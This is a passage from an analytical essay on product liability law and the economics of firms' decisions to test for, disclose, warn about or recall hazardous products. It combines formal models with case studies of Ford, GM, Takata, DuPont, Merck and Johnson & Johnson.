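In the model, courts know the right level of care and firms meet it exactly, but Daughety and Reinganum point out that care is often hard to judge after an accident. Blueprints may survive, but they don't show how carefully a factory followed them. If neither courts nor buyers can observe care, a firm that is not liable has no reason to take more than the minimum, and negligence cannot correct this. Strict liability can correct it because the firm saves money on every accident it prevents.

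A more common problem is that courts can judge care, but not predictably. Daughety and Reinganum cite a 1986 model by Craswell and Calfee in which uncertainty about the standard makes negligence resemble strict liability. A careful firm that still expects to lose half its cases bears half the losses, so hiding a harm of $6 is no more profitable for it than for a strictly liable firm sued by half its victims. Victims who never sue also make strict liability more like negligence, so the two rules are closer in practice than in the table.

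The biggest gap between the model and the law is probably the duty to warn. Polinsky and Shavell note that their negligence rule covers only how a firm makes its product, not whether it warns buyers. But a court can also find a firm negligent for not disclosing a danger it knew about. If failing to warn made the firm with the $6 harm liable for that harm, silence would cost it $6 per unit, and it would disclose the danger. Buyers could then conclude that a silent firm had never tested, and the figures would return to those in the first column of the table. A duty to warn that victims can enforce therefore works like a disclosure mandate, and like a mandate it lowers the value of testing from $0.53 to $0.22.

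Choi and Spier (2024), in *Liability for Non-Disclosure in Equity Financing*, modeled liability to investors for withholding information. In their model, an entrepreneur who faces no such liability withholds bad news too often and pursues projects that waste money. Liability discourages both. Like the buyers in the example, investors pay too much because the seller kept quiet, but a warning could not help them use their purchase more safely.

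### Care that comes after the test

Polinsky and Shavell assume that a firm must choose its level of care before it learns how harmful its product is. In practice, manufacturers often test a prototype and then change it. Suppose a guard costing $0.75 per unit cuts the harm from $6 to $4 but does nothing for a product whose harm is $4. A firm that hasn't tested its product won't fit the guard, because the guard would reduce harm by only $0.40 on average. A strictly liable firm that finds a harm of $6 will fit it and earn $0.25 rather than $0.10. This option raises the value of testing from $0.22 to $0.25.

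Under a negligence rule that allows silence, the firm can earn $0.25 by fitting the guard and proving that it works, or $0.33 by leaving it off and saying nothing, so it leaves the guard off. Whether that is negligent depends on whether the court judges the firm by what a typical firm knew or by what this firm knew. The guard was not worth its cost given what a typical firm knew, but it was given what this firm knew, since it would have prevented $2 of harm. Judging a firm by its own knowledge makes a firm that has tested behave more safely, but it also gives a firm a reason not to test.

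Relaxing this assumption therefore strengthens the case for strict liability. A 1995 model by Daughety and Reinganum supports the same conclusion. In the model, firms search for a safer design before they sell, and the search is more profitable the more units they expect to sell. Because safe products sell in greater numbers under strict liability, firms have more reason to keep searching.

### When the firm cannot pay

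In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish defendants who never come to court from defendants who come but cannot pay the full award. This matters for disclosure because a firm that victims rarely sue still pays more, on average, for a more harmful product, while a firm that has run out of money does not.

Suppose a strictly liable firm's assets cover only $3 of harm per unit. It pays $3 whether the harm is $4 or $6, and the buyer bears the other $1 or $3. Buyers want to know which it is, but the firm's costs are the same in both cases, so its price doesn't reveal the harm. The profits are those in the middle column of the table. A silent firm earns $0.33 whatever it knows, and hiding a harm of $6 is as profitable as it is under negligence. If the victims are neighbours instead of buyers, the firm earns $2 per unit in either case and has no reason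 to test.

Insurance would help, since an insurer could pay what the firm cannot. But *The judgment proof problem* (1986) gives a reason why such firms may not buy enough. An injurer with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay, so he may sensibly go without. If he does insure, and the insurer can't monitor him well, he may take less care than he would without insurance.

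Friehe and Schulte (2024), in *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, modeled testing by firms in this position when they face liability and a regulator must approve the product. They found that a firm may test too little when it doesn't bear the full cost of the harm. It may also test too much, under either full or limited liability, so making the firm pay more does not reliably produce the right amount of testing.

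Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, asked how the law should treat a firm that cannot pay for all the damage it might cause and has its own suspicions about the product before it investigates. They showed that a legal system loses nothing by ignoring what the firm said about those suspicions beforehand and basing what the firm owes after an accident only on the evidence it had gathered by then. A court using such a rule would have to see the firm's test results, including any it never showed to buyers.

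## After a product is sold, when does it pay to warn, recall or keep quiet?

Owners have already paid, so warning them earns a firm nothing and may bring lawsuits. A firm that discovers a hazard after the sale needs some other reason to disclose it, such as its reputation or the law.

### The duties to warn and to recall

More than 30 states have adopted some version of the post-sale duty to warn in section 10 of the 1998 Restatement, according to Spier's *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2011). Some states still reject it.

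Where a post-sale duty to warn exists, its limits are unsettled. Medmarc's *Post-Sale Duties*, an insurer's guide for medical device makers, describes a duty to warn of newly discovered risks even if the product was not defective when sold. Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016), from a law firm, says that better safety technology, such as automatic braking, can trigger the duty, as can accident reports. Telling every past customer about each improvement would be very expensive, and critics think it unreasonable to require this. In December 2025, lawyers were also still arguing about who owes the duty. Litigation over the Paragard contraceptive device concerns whether a company that took over the product in 2017 must warn women who had received it earlier from the original maker, Teva. Yeary (2025), writing on a blog for defence lawyers, thought that this would stretch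 the duty too far.

Under American law, a firm that finds a hazard in a product it has sold often has to warn owners but seldom has to recall the product. Under section 11 of the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order under a statute or regulation requires the recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. A firm that volunteers to recall a product therefore takes on a new legal risk. Bexis (2024), on the same blog, quotes the high courts of Kentucky and Kansas, which both held that recalls are a matter for government agencies.

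### Buying the product back

In Spier's model, a maker learns how dangerous its product is, and owners learn how much they value it, only after the sale. The maker can pay a fixed cost to contact all owners, then warn them or offer to buy the product back. Ideally, each owner stops using the product if its expected harm exceeds its value to them, as long as the total gain from owners stopping covers the cost of contacting everyone.

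Suppose a firm has sold camping stoves, and the value owners place on them is spread evenly between $20 and $120. Everyone expected the average harm to be a few dollars per stove, but the firm discovers a bad valve that raises it to $80. The 60 percent of owners who value their stove at less than $80 should stop using it. That would save an average of $18 per stove sold, before the cost of contacting owners.

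If the firm isn't liable, it does nothing. If it is strictly liable, owners know that it will compensate them for any injury, so a warning alone gives them no reason to stop. The firm has to pay them to stop. If it offers a price p, its cost per stove is

p × G(p) + h × (1 − G(p)) + F

Here G(p) is the share of owners who accept, h is the expected harm and F is the cost per stove of contacting owners. With these numbers, the cost is lowest when p is $50, and only 30 percent of owners return their stoves. The firm could offer up to $80 without losing money, but it would also have to pay the higher price to owners who would have accepted $50. The firm underpays because it is the only buyer for its faulty stoves, as sole buyers usually do.

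The buyback saves the firm $30 on 30 percent of the stoves, or $9 per stove sold. If contacting owners costs more than $9 per stove sold, the firm won't offer the buyback, even though the best response would be worth $18. Under strict liability, firms therefore offer too few buybacks and pay too little for the products they buy back.

Spier found that a negligence-based duty to warn does better. The firm pays for injuries only if it failed to give a warning that was worth its cost. It warns whenever contacting owners costs less than $18 per stove, because silence would leave it liable for $80 per stove. Warned owners bear their own losses, so only the 60 percent who should stop using their stoves do so. But the court must know the size of the hazard, the cost of reaching owners and how much they value the product, and Spier called these "heroic assumptions". Under strict liability, the court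 only has to observe the injuries.

### What happens to the design

In an extension of the model, the firm can spend money before the sale to reduce the chance that the product is dangerous. Buyers see this spending and pay more for a safer design. Suppose it costs $5 per stove to contact owners. The bad valve then causes a loss of $80 per stove if nobody acts, $71.50 with the buyback and $67 with the warning. Reducing the chance of a bad valve by one percentage point is therefore worth 80, 71.5 or 67 cents per stove, respectively.

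The firm therefore spends the most on safe design when it has no liability and the least under the duty to warn. The duty to warn is still the best of the three rules in Spier's model, because a cheap remedy after the sale makes safe design less valuable.

The ranking of the rules may change if buyers can't judge the design, which is probably more common with a part like a valve. Under the duty to warn, a bad valve then costs the firm only the $5 for contacting owners, because a warning ends its liability. Under strict liability, it costs $76 per stove, including the buyback. Spier did not fully analyse this case, but she expected that strict liability might give firms a better reason to design safely. She also suggested supplementing the duty to warn with mandatory testing or liability for careless design.

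### When silence is cheaper

Spier's model, like Polinsky and Shavell's, leaves out victims who never recover damages. Suppose another firm has sold 100,000 pressure cookers and then learns that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $500,000 injury. No one has been hurt yet, but the firm can expect 100 injuries and $50 million in harm. A warning would cost $2 million and prevent 60 percent of the injuries, while a recall would cost $15 million and prevent 90 percent.

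The table shows what each choice costs the firm. In the last three columns, a quarter of victims receive compensation if the firm stays silent, and everyone entitled to compensation receives it if the firm discloses the risk.

| Choice | Injuries | Strict liability, all victims recover | Strict liability, a quarter recover after silence | Negligence, reasonable care means a recall | Negligence, a warning is enough |
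|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 100 | $50m | $12.5m | $12.5m | $12.5m |
| Warn | 40 | $22m | $22m | $22m | $2m |
| Recall | 10 | $20m | $20m | $15m | $15m |

If every victim recovers damages, a strictly liable firm chooses the recall, which also costs society the least. If only a quarter would recover, the firm saves $7.5 million by staying silent, and there are 90 more injuries than with a recall. Under strict liability, silence costs the firm less than a recall whenever fewer than 40 percent of victims would recover, because 40 percent of $50 million is $20 million, the cost of a recall.

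Under negligence, a timely recall ends the firm's liability, so it costs only $15 million. Silence costs less only if fewer than 30 percent of victims would recover damages. This assumes the court treats a recall as reasonable care and makes a careless firm pay for all the injuries, including those a recall would not have prevented.

But American courts usually require only a warning. If a warning ended liability, the firm would issue one at any recovery rate above 4 percent, and 40 people would be hurt instead of 10. In practice a warning protects the firm less, because people can still bring claims for manufacturing defects.

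The result also depends on how many owners respond to the recall. The recall has a lower total cost than the warning only if it prevents more than 86 percent of the injuries. Spier cites an estimate that a third of recalled vehicles are never fixed, and the share is much higher for toys and appliances. If a third of the cookers stayed in use, a warning would be better than a recall.

The illustration also leaves out future sales, regulators, employees who might leak the test results, and punitive damages. A court could in principle multiply a silent firm's damages to make up for the victims who never sue. Some economists have reported that when a firm announces a recall, its market value falls by much more than the recall's direct cost. Others dispute this, but if it is true, it makes silence more attractive. But a firm that expects to keep selling for years may benefit from a reputation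 for honesty.

### Why announcing a hazard can cost more than the hazard

The most important assumption is that more victims recover damages if the firm warns. If only a quarter recovered damages whether or not it warned, silence would still cost the firm $12.5 million, but a warning would cost $7 million, so the firm would warn.

Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, modelled a firm that learns its product may be dangerous and must decide whether to withdraw it from sale. He assumed that a recall acts as a public admission of the danger, which prompts claims from people the product has already injured. For example, no suits had been filed when Bayer withdrew the cholesterol drug Baycol, but nearly 15,000 followed within a year.

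Let V be the value of continuing to sell the product, q the chance that it is harmful, H the harm to each user if it is, and a the number of past sales for each future sale. Let s be the share of injured users whose injuries the product really caused. In the model, this share of injured users wins compensation if there is no recall, but after a recall all of them do. Withdrawing the product is best for society when

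V < s × q × H

but the firm withdraws it only when

V < [s × (1 + a) − a] × q × H

If s is 60 percent and past sales equal future sales, the term in brackets is 0.2 instead of 0.6, so the firm gives the harm only a third of the weight it should. The more units the firm has already sold, the more reason it has to keep selling. It also has less reason to pay for research into the danger, because it is less likely to act on what it finds.

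The same effect appears in the pressure cooker example. If 50 people had already been injured when the firm discovered the fault, a recall would cost it $45 million under strict liability, including $25 million in damages to those victims. Staying silent would then cost the firm less than a recall if fewer than 60 percent of all victims would recover damages, up from 40 percent if no one had yet been injured.

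Ben-Shahar proposed reducing liability for firms that recall their products. This makes the most sense if, as in his main model, many of the extra claimants after a recall were hurt by something other than the product. But in the cooker example, the product did injure the extra claimants, and reducing their awards would leave them worse off than the law intends. He recognised that consumers would receive less compensation, but argued that the change would also prevent injuries.

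### Keeping later repairs out of evidence

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 is meant to let a firm fix a hazard without worrying that the fix will be used against it in court. Under the text in Justia's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*, if a firm takes a step that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the victim can't use that step to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. A judge may still allow the evidence for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the firm disputes that a safer design was feasible, showing that it was.

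In Ben-Shahar's model, the rule solves the problem completely if it stops a recall from increasing the share of past victims who win. He accepted that it would do less in practice, because people still learn from a recall what hurt them, even if the jury doesn't hear about it.

The rule also does not exclude evidence of a repair or other measure that the firm took before the injury, even if the firm took it after making the product. The rule-makers explained this in a note on the 1997 amendment (reproduced in Justia, 2010). In the cooker example, every injury happens after the recall, so the rule would not stop any of the ten remaining victims from using the recall as evidence. It would protect the firm only against people hurt before the recall.

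Federal courts once disagreed about whether the rule limiting evidence of later repairs applied to product cases. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit refused to apply it, as Stephenson discusses in *Alone and Out of Excuses*. A 1997 amendment settled the question for federal courts by adding product defects to the rule. State courts have their own rules. In 1974, the California Supreme Court allowed evidence of later repairs in strict liability cases, reasoning that a mass producer would improve its product anyway to avoid more lawsuits. Ben-Shahar's model shows why this reasoning might be wrong if the improvement prompts claims from past victims.

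Texas's version of the rule, reproduced in Texas Evidence's *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence*, goes further by letting a victim use a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser as proof of the defect. A firm that notifies its Texas customers of a defect in writing therefore gives them evidence to use against it.

It is also unclear how much the federal rule changes what firms do. *Rationale*, a chapter of an evidence treatise, suggests that even without the rule, a lawyer would tell the owner of a dangerous property to repair it after an accident, because the owner now knows about the danger and would be in a worse position after a second accident.

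### Does telling victims lead to more claims?

Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where a patient may not know that a mistake caused a bad outcome. In July 2001, the University of Michigan Health System began to investigate claims itself. When it found an error, it admitted fault and offered compensation, and it defended the other claims vigorously. By February 2003, it had also linked the programme to its work on patient safety.

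*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007, before and after the program began. Rates of claims and lawsuits are per 100,000 hospital discharges and outpatient visits.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month | 2.13 | 0.75 |
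| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Share of closed claims that led to payment | 50.5% | 42.8% |

Total liability costs fell by 59 percent relative to the health system's revenue. Internal incident reports from staff rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008, even though they now fed into a programme that could lead to payments.

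The study had no comparison group, and several of its authors worked for the health system. Michigan had limited malpractice awards in 1994, and claims were falling across the state in the later years of the study. The claims rate at the health system had been stable until the programme began, which makes it more likely that the programme contributed to the decline there. But the researchers could not tell from the data how many claims came from patients whom the hospital had told about an error. Kachalia and colleagues concluded only that a hospital could disclose errors and offer compensation without increasing its costs. They could not say what would happen if it disclosed errors without offering compensation.

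Apology laws come closer to testing disclosure without compensation. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia bar patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice case, in the hope that more apologies will mean fewer lawsuits. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) tested this with records from a national insurer that covered about 90 percent of American doctors in one specialty from 2004 to 2011. The paper does not name the specialty because of the insurer's confidentiality terms.

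The apology laws made little difference for doctors who regularly performed surgery. For doctors who did not, the laws raised the probability of a lawsuit to almost one and a half times the national average and increased the average payment. McMichael and colleagues thought that surgical patients were more likely to know the risks already, while other patients might learn of a mistake only from the apology. They advised doctors to apologise only as part of a disclosure programme.

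Earlier studies of apology laws by Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu used public data that left out claims with no payment, and their results were mixed. McMichael (2021), in *Insuring Apologies*, examined 19 years of malpractice insurance premiums and found that the laws raised them by 10 to 16 percent, or about $1,700 a year for internists, $5,000 for general surgeons and $7,200 for obstetricians. The increase for surgeons is hard to reconcile with the 2019 finding, so the explanation based on what patients already know may be incomplete.

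Neither study of the laws observed whether doctors apologised. The laws may have led only some doctors to apologise, in which case the effect on patients who received an apology would be larger than the average effect. The Michigan results may also be a poor guide to what happens when a firm warns thousands of strangers and offers them no money.

In the cooker example, if a quarter of victims recover damages when the firm is silent and a warning raises that share by half, about the size of the increase for non-surgeons, to 37.5 percent, the warning costs the firm $9.5 million and silence costs $12.5 million. Under strict liability, silence is cheaper only if a warning more than doubles the share who recover, to above 52.5 percent. That could easily happen when lawyers advertise for clients after a recall, as they did after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004.

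## What have firms done with hazards they knew about?

In the pressure cooker example, a firm stays silent when it expects few victims to recover damages. Real managers can only guess how many will, and they seldom write down why they kept quiet. In a few cases, though, lawsuits and prosecutions have made a firm's emails, test reports and minutes public. Five of the six firms below kept selling their products for years after they had evidence of a hazard. The sixth, the maker of Tylenol, recalled its product within days.

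### The Ford Pinto

In 1970 Ford began selling the Pinto, a small, cheap car with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. In Ford's own crash tests, a rear impact at about 20 miles an hour made the tank leak. The company knew of remedies that cost a few dollars a car but sold the car without them. In 1972 another driver hit a Pinto that had stalled on a California freeway, and the fire killed Lilly Gray and badly burned her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. A California appeal court held Ford responsible in 1981 (Leigey and Stelzmiller, 2022). The case is known for its large punitive award, which was later reduced.

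According to the popular account, Ford's managers calculated that burned customers would cost less than an $11 repair to each vehicle, so they chose not to make the repair. This account rests on a 1973 Ford memo that *Mother Jones* publicised in 1977. The memo compared the $137 million cost of spending $11 on each of 12.5 million vehicles with a cost of $49.5 million for 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles.

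Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, reexamined the documents in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) and found that Ford had written the memo for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, to argue against a proposed rule. The memo dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers and covered vehicles sold by the whole American industry. Its figure of about $200,000 per life came from NHTSA and measured the loss to society, not what Ford expected to pay in court. The jury in the Grimshaw case never saw the memo.

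Schwartz also put the deaths from rear-end Pinto fires at 27. A columnist at the trade publication WardsAuto who had repeated the legend of the exploding Pinto corrected it after a Ford manager pointed him to Schwartz's count. But Schwartz did not clear Ford. Ford did run the crash tests and reject the remedies, and the Pinto had somewhat more than its share of fatal rear-end fires, although its overall safety record was about average for a small car.

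Ford maintained that the Pinto met the federal standards in force when it built the car. Under pressure from NHTSA, Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars in June 1978. Two months later, three teenagers died when a van struck their Pinto in Indiana, and the state prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide. According to the law professor Epstein (1980), hostile publicity led the court to move the trial about fifty miles to the town of Winamac. The jury acquitted Ford.

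### The General Motors ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Saturn Ion, the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars turned so easily that a driver's knee could knock the key out of the "run" position. That shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes, and cut power to the module that fires the airbags. GM admitted in a 2015 settlement how it had handled the fault, and prosecutors attached the settlement to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

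In 2001 and early 2002 the supplier's tests showed that the switch did not meet GM's specification for turning force. The engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on. The Ion went on sale in 2002, and customers, GM test drivers and journalists soon reported that engines were cutting out. GM opened an engineering inquiry in November 2004 and closed it four months later because no remedy offered "an acceptable business case". One remedy, a small change to the head of the key, would have cost less than a dollar a car, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*.

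In June 2005 GM told the press it did not consider the fault a safety concern. It also sent dealers a bulletin about the problem, and the manager who controlled the wording left out the word "stall" to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. Only about 430 customers received the key insert the bulletin recommended.

In April 2006 the engineer approved a stiffer switch for new cars but kept the old part number, against GM's normal practice. The change made new cars safer, but owners of older ones were not told about the hazard. Anyone who later compared the two switches had to take them apart to see a difference.

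Airbags had by then failed to open in several fatal crashes. In February 2007, a Wisconsin police officer suggested in a report on a crash that killed two teenagers that the position of the key had disabled the airbags. Researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion two months later. GM's investigators did not make the connection until the spring of 2012, after some of them visited a salvage yard and tested old Cobalts with scales made for weighing fish.

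Carmakers have five working days to report a safety defect to NHTSA. GM reported its faulty ignition switch about 20 months late. Its staff spent that time choosing a remedy and trying to explain why later cars seemed unaffected. In November 2013 they showed NHTSA slides on how quickly GM dealt with defects, citing an average of 13 days between starting the formal recall process and reaching a decision. Meanwhile, dealers sold about 800 used cars with the faulty switch, under a GM certificate that covered the ignition system.

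The explanation for the later cars came from outside GM. In April 2013 a lawyer suing over a woman's death in Georgia questioned the switch engineer under oath and showed him X-ray photographs of an old switch and a newer one. The engineer denied knowing of any change, but the next day he took two switches apart and saw that the part had been changed. GM settled for $5 million on the advice of its outside lawyers. The first recall followed in February 2014.

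Congress had set no criminal penalty for missing the five-day deadline, unlike in the consumer-product law under which prosecutors later pursued the appliance maker Gree. Prosecutors therefore charged GM with concealing facts from its regulator and with wire fraud, and agreed to drop the charges after three years if it complied with the agreement. GM paid $900 million. It spent another $575 million settling most of the civil lawsuits, according to the Associated Press' *GM Reaches Deal With Feds Over Ignition Switch Issue*, and expected to pay more than $600 million from a victims' fund, according to a company statement on Car News Cafe. Prosecutors charged no employees that day. GM acknowledged 15 deaths, while Bloomberg (2015) reported at least 124 and the Associated Press at least 169. The gap partly reflects how hard it is to show, years later, why an airbag did not open.

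### Takata's airbags

The Japanese company Takata made more than a fifth of the world's airbag systems in 2015. Many of its inflators used ammonium nitrate, an unstable compound, and from about 2000 some burst in tests. Carmakers generally required passing test reports before Takata could start supplying them, so its staff altered the results. According to the admissions in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, three executives commonly called this "XX-ing" the data. In 2005 one of them wrote that they had "no choice", and another that they needed to "cross the bridge together".

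Inflators began bursting in cars on the road in about 2008, and the same executives kept withholding test results from the carmakers. Senior management learned of at least some of the falsification by 2009. Takata disciplined nobody until 2015, and before then it promoted some of the people most involved. By January 2017 the inflators had killed at least 16 people worldwide and injured more than 180, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Takata agrees to plead guilty and pay $1 billion for hiding air bag defect* (2017).

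Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud for deceiving the carmakers that bought its airbags. Prosecutors calculated its gain at $482 million, and the fine range under the sentencing guidelines was $771 million to $1.54 billion. The fine was set at $25 million because Takata could not pay a fine in that range and also compensate its victims. It agreed to pay $850 million to carmakers and $125 million to injured people, and filed for bankruptcy in June 2017.

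### DuPont and PFOA

From 1951, DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. The risk was mainly to the plant's workers and neighbours, so it gave customers no reason to pay less for Teflon.

*Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (Nakayama, 2005) gives the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) account of what DuPont knew about the chemical PFOA. In 1981 DuPont studied pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. In 1987 it understood that tap water in nearby homes contained more PFOA than its own guideline allowed, and it confirmed this in 1988 and 1991. A federal statute required DuPont to tell the EPA immediately about information pointing to a substantial risk, but it did not report either finding. When the EPA asked in 1997 for what DuPont knew about PFOA's toxicity,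 DuPont left out the 1981 data. The EPA learned of both findings in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer for local residents, who had obtained the documents by suing DuPont.

DuPont faced a maximum penalty of $183.8 million for withholding the placenta data alone, at up to $27,500 a day for nearly 20 years. But it could argue that the human data merely confirmed similar results in animals that it had already reported. If a judge had agreed, the maximum would have dropped to $6.1 million. DuPont could also argue that a five-year time limit applied, which would have cut the maximum to $16.6 million. The EPA settled all eight of its allegations for a $10.25 million penalty and $6.25 million of environmental projects. The $10.25 million penalty was the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained, according to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours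 Company PFOA Settlements*. DuPont admitted no liability and said that it had interpreted the reporting rules differently.

In February 2017 DuPont settled thousands of residents' pollution claims for about $670 million. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, argue that polluting still made sense for its shareholders, given a reasonable estimate of the odds of detection, even though prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health. They studied internal DuPont documents that had come out in trials, and in an earlier version they ruled out ignorance and bad governance as explanations.

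Delay accounts for much of this. The published documents include a memo of a 1984 meeting. For a firm that discounts future costs at 10 percent a year, a $670 million bill due in 2017 amounted to about $29 million in 1984, before any allowance for the chance that it would never arrive. The choice could therefore have been profitable, but this doesn't show that managers made the calculation, and the conclusion depends on the odds of detection that Shapira and Zingales assume. The documents also came from lawsuits, in which plaintiffs' lawyers look for damaging papers, so they may not be representative.

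### Merck and Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States in 1999. In March 2000 Merck received the results of a trial in about 8,000 arthritis patients. Half took Vioxx and half took an older drug, naproxen. The Vioxx patients had about four times as many heart attacks.

Merck gave the results of its trial comparing Vioxx with naproxen to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a medical journal published them in November 2000. Merck attributed the higher rate of heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx to naproxen protecting the heart, but the trial could not test this explanation because no patients took a placebo. In September 2001 the FDA warned Merck that its marketing played down the heart attacks, and Vioxx's label changed in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after its own placebo-controlled trial found about twice as many heart attacks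 and strokes among people taking it.

The journal later criticised the first article for leaving out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. Merck's side replied that the heart attacks happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance. The main question in the lawsuits was whether Merck had warned doctors adequately. Merck won most of the cases that reached a jury, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the rest without admitting fault. In 2011 it agreed to pay $950 million more and plead guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use.

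Vioxx is the hardest of these cases to call concealment, because anyone who read the journal in 2000 could see the higher rate of heart attacks. The dispute was over how Merck interpreted the evidence for doctors, and a misleading interpretation can be almost as effective as silence at keeping people from acting on a hazard.

### The Tylenol recall

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died from taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide after the capsules left the factory. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made Tylenol, warned the public and within a week recalled about 31 million bottles across the country, at a cost of more than $100 million. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from over a third to less than a tenth. It recovered most of the loss within about a year, after the company introduced tamper-resistant packaging.

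Johnson & Johnson had an unusually easy choice in the Tylenol recall, which business schools teach as proof that candour benefits firms. Local officials had already announced the poisonings, so the company could not have kept them secret. It had also caused no earlier injuries itself, so the recall could not prompt the many old claims that Ben-Shahar described. Victims' families did sue over the packaging, and the company settled with them in 1991. The case still shows that customers can forgive a firm that acts quickly on a danger it did not create.

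### Concealment or organisational failure

Firms can also stay silent because the people who each know part of a hazard never combine what they know. GM's directors hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) supports this explanation for most of the period. He wrote that the fault "passed through an astonishing number of committees" (quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014), and he could not establish who had made the decisions. Insurance Journal (2014) highlighted a safety team that tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot.

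The statement of facts that GM admitted shows how this could happen. Some employees understood by 2001 that a loss of electrical power would disable the airbags, but the engineers who studied the stalling cars in 2005 did not have this in mind, so they treated the fault as a nuisance. According to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*, Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said that Valukas had found no conspiracy and no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost. GM's rejection of a cheap fix because of its cost is consistent with that finding, since the engineers thought they were weighing the expense against an inconvenience.

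The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* disputed this account, objecting that Valukas had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims on the recalled cars that GM itself had reported to NHTSA. In a letter to him, the campaign group called the report "a corporate defense against criminal charges" (Center for Auto Safety, 2014). Valukas chaired a law firm that already worked for GM, and he helped represent the company in the 2015 settlement.

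His account fits the first ten years better than the last two. If a firm is silent only because nobody has connected the evidence, it should disclose soon after somebody does. Somebody at GM did so in the spring of 2012, but the company did not tell the regulator until February 2014. Leaving the word "stall" out of the bulletin was also deliberate, although the manager who edited it probably did not know about the airbags.

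Takata's executives knew what the tests showed and changed the results, but the compliance staff still missed the fraud, which people discussed openly in emails. DuPont failed to pass on the 1981 study after the EPA asked for it. Scattered knowledge within the company does not easily explain that failure, although DuPont's reading of its legal duty might explain some of the silence. Staff at Ford and Merck had the relevant results and argued about what the results required them to do.

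Whether the firm hid the hazard or failed to recognise it made no difference to the driver of a Cobalt, but it matters for deterrence. Higher damages can dissuade a manager from hiding a test report. They do much less when nobody realises there is a decision to make, unless they push the firm to reorganise how it collects and shares reports of danger. The doctrine of constructive knowledge partly avoids this problem by treating a firm as knowing what it should have known.

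### How long silence lasted and what ended it

| Case | Early evidence inside the firm | Outsiders learn of it, or the firm acts | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Pinto | Crash tests, about 1970 | Recall, 1978 | Press, lawsuits and NHTSA |
| GM switch | Weak switch, 2001; airbag link, 2012 | Recall, 2014 | A victim's lawyer |
| Takata | Failed tests, about 2000 | Ruptures on the road, from about 2008 | Injuries and investigations |
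| DuPont | Placenta study, 1981 | EPA receives the data, 2001 | A residents' lawyer |
| Merck | Trial results, 2000 | Publication, 2000; withdrawal, 2004 | Merck's own later trial |
| Tylenol | None | Recall within a week, 1982 | Local officials |

Most often, the firms kept selling and told the people in danger little or nothing. GM did this while quietly repairing the problem in new cars. None of the five firms stopped research altogether, and Merck's further research led it to end sales.

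Litigation discovery did more than regulators to expose the GM and DuPont evidence. NHTSA asked GM about airbag failures in Cobalts and Ions as early as 2007 but did not identify the ignition switch as the cause. The EPA wrote to DuPont for information four years before a private lawyer sent the agency the answer. Both agencies depended on the firms to disclose what they knew. Shapira and Zingales identify firms' control over information as a common reason why lawsuits, regulation and reputation all failed at once.

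### The cases that nobody knows about

All these cases are on record because somebody found out, so firms that hid a hazard successfully are missing. Most firms that dealt with a hazard promptly are missing too, because historians seldom write about ordinary recalls.

Relying on famous cases can lead readers to overestimate how often firms conceal hazards and how much concealment costs them. Suppose that 100 firms each discover a serious hazard. Sixty warn people and forty stay silent, and outsiders eventually expose ten of the forty. If only one of the sixty warnings becomes famous, the casebooks will contain ten concealments and one disclosure. A reader might conclude that about 90 percent of firms hide what they find, when the true share is 40 percent. If each exposed firm pays $500 million, concealment will seem to cost that much, but the average across all forty silent firms is $125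 million.

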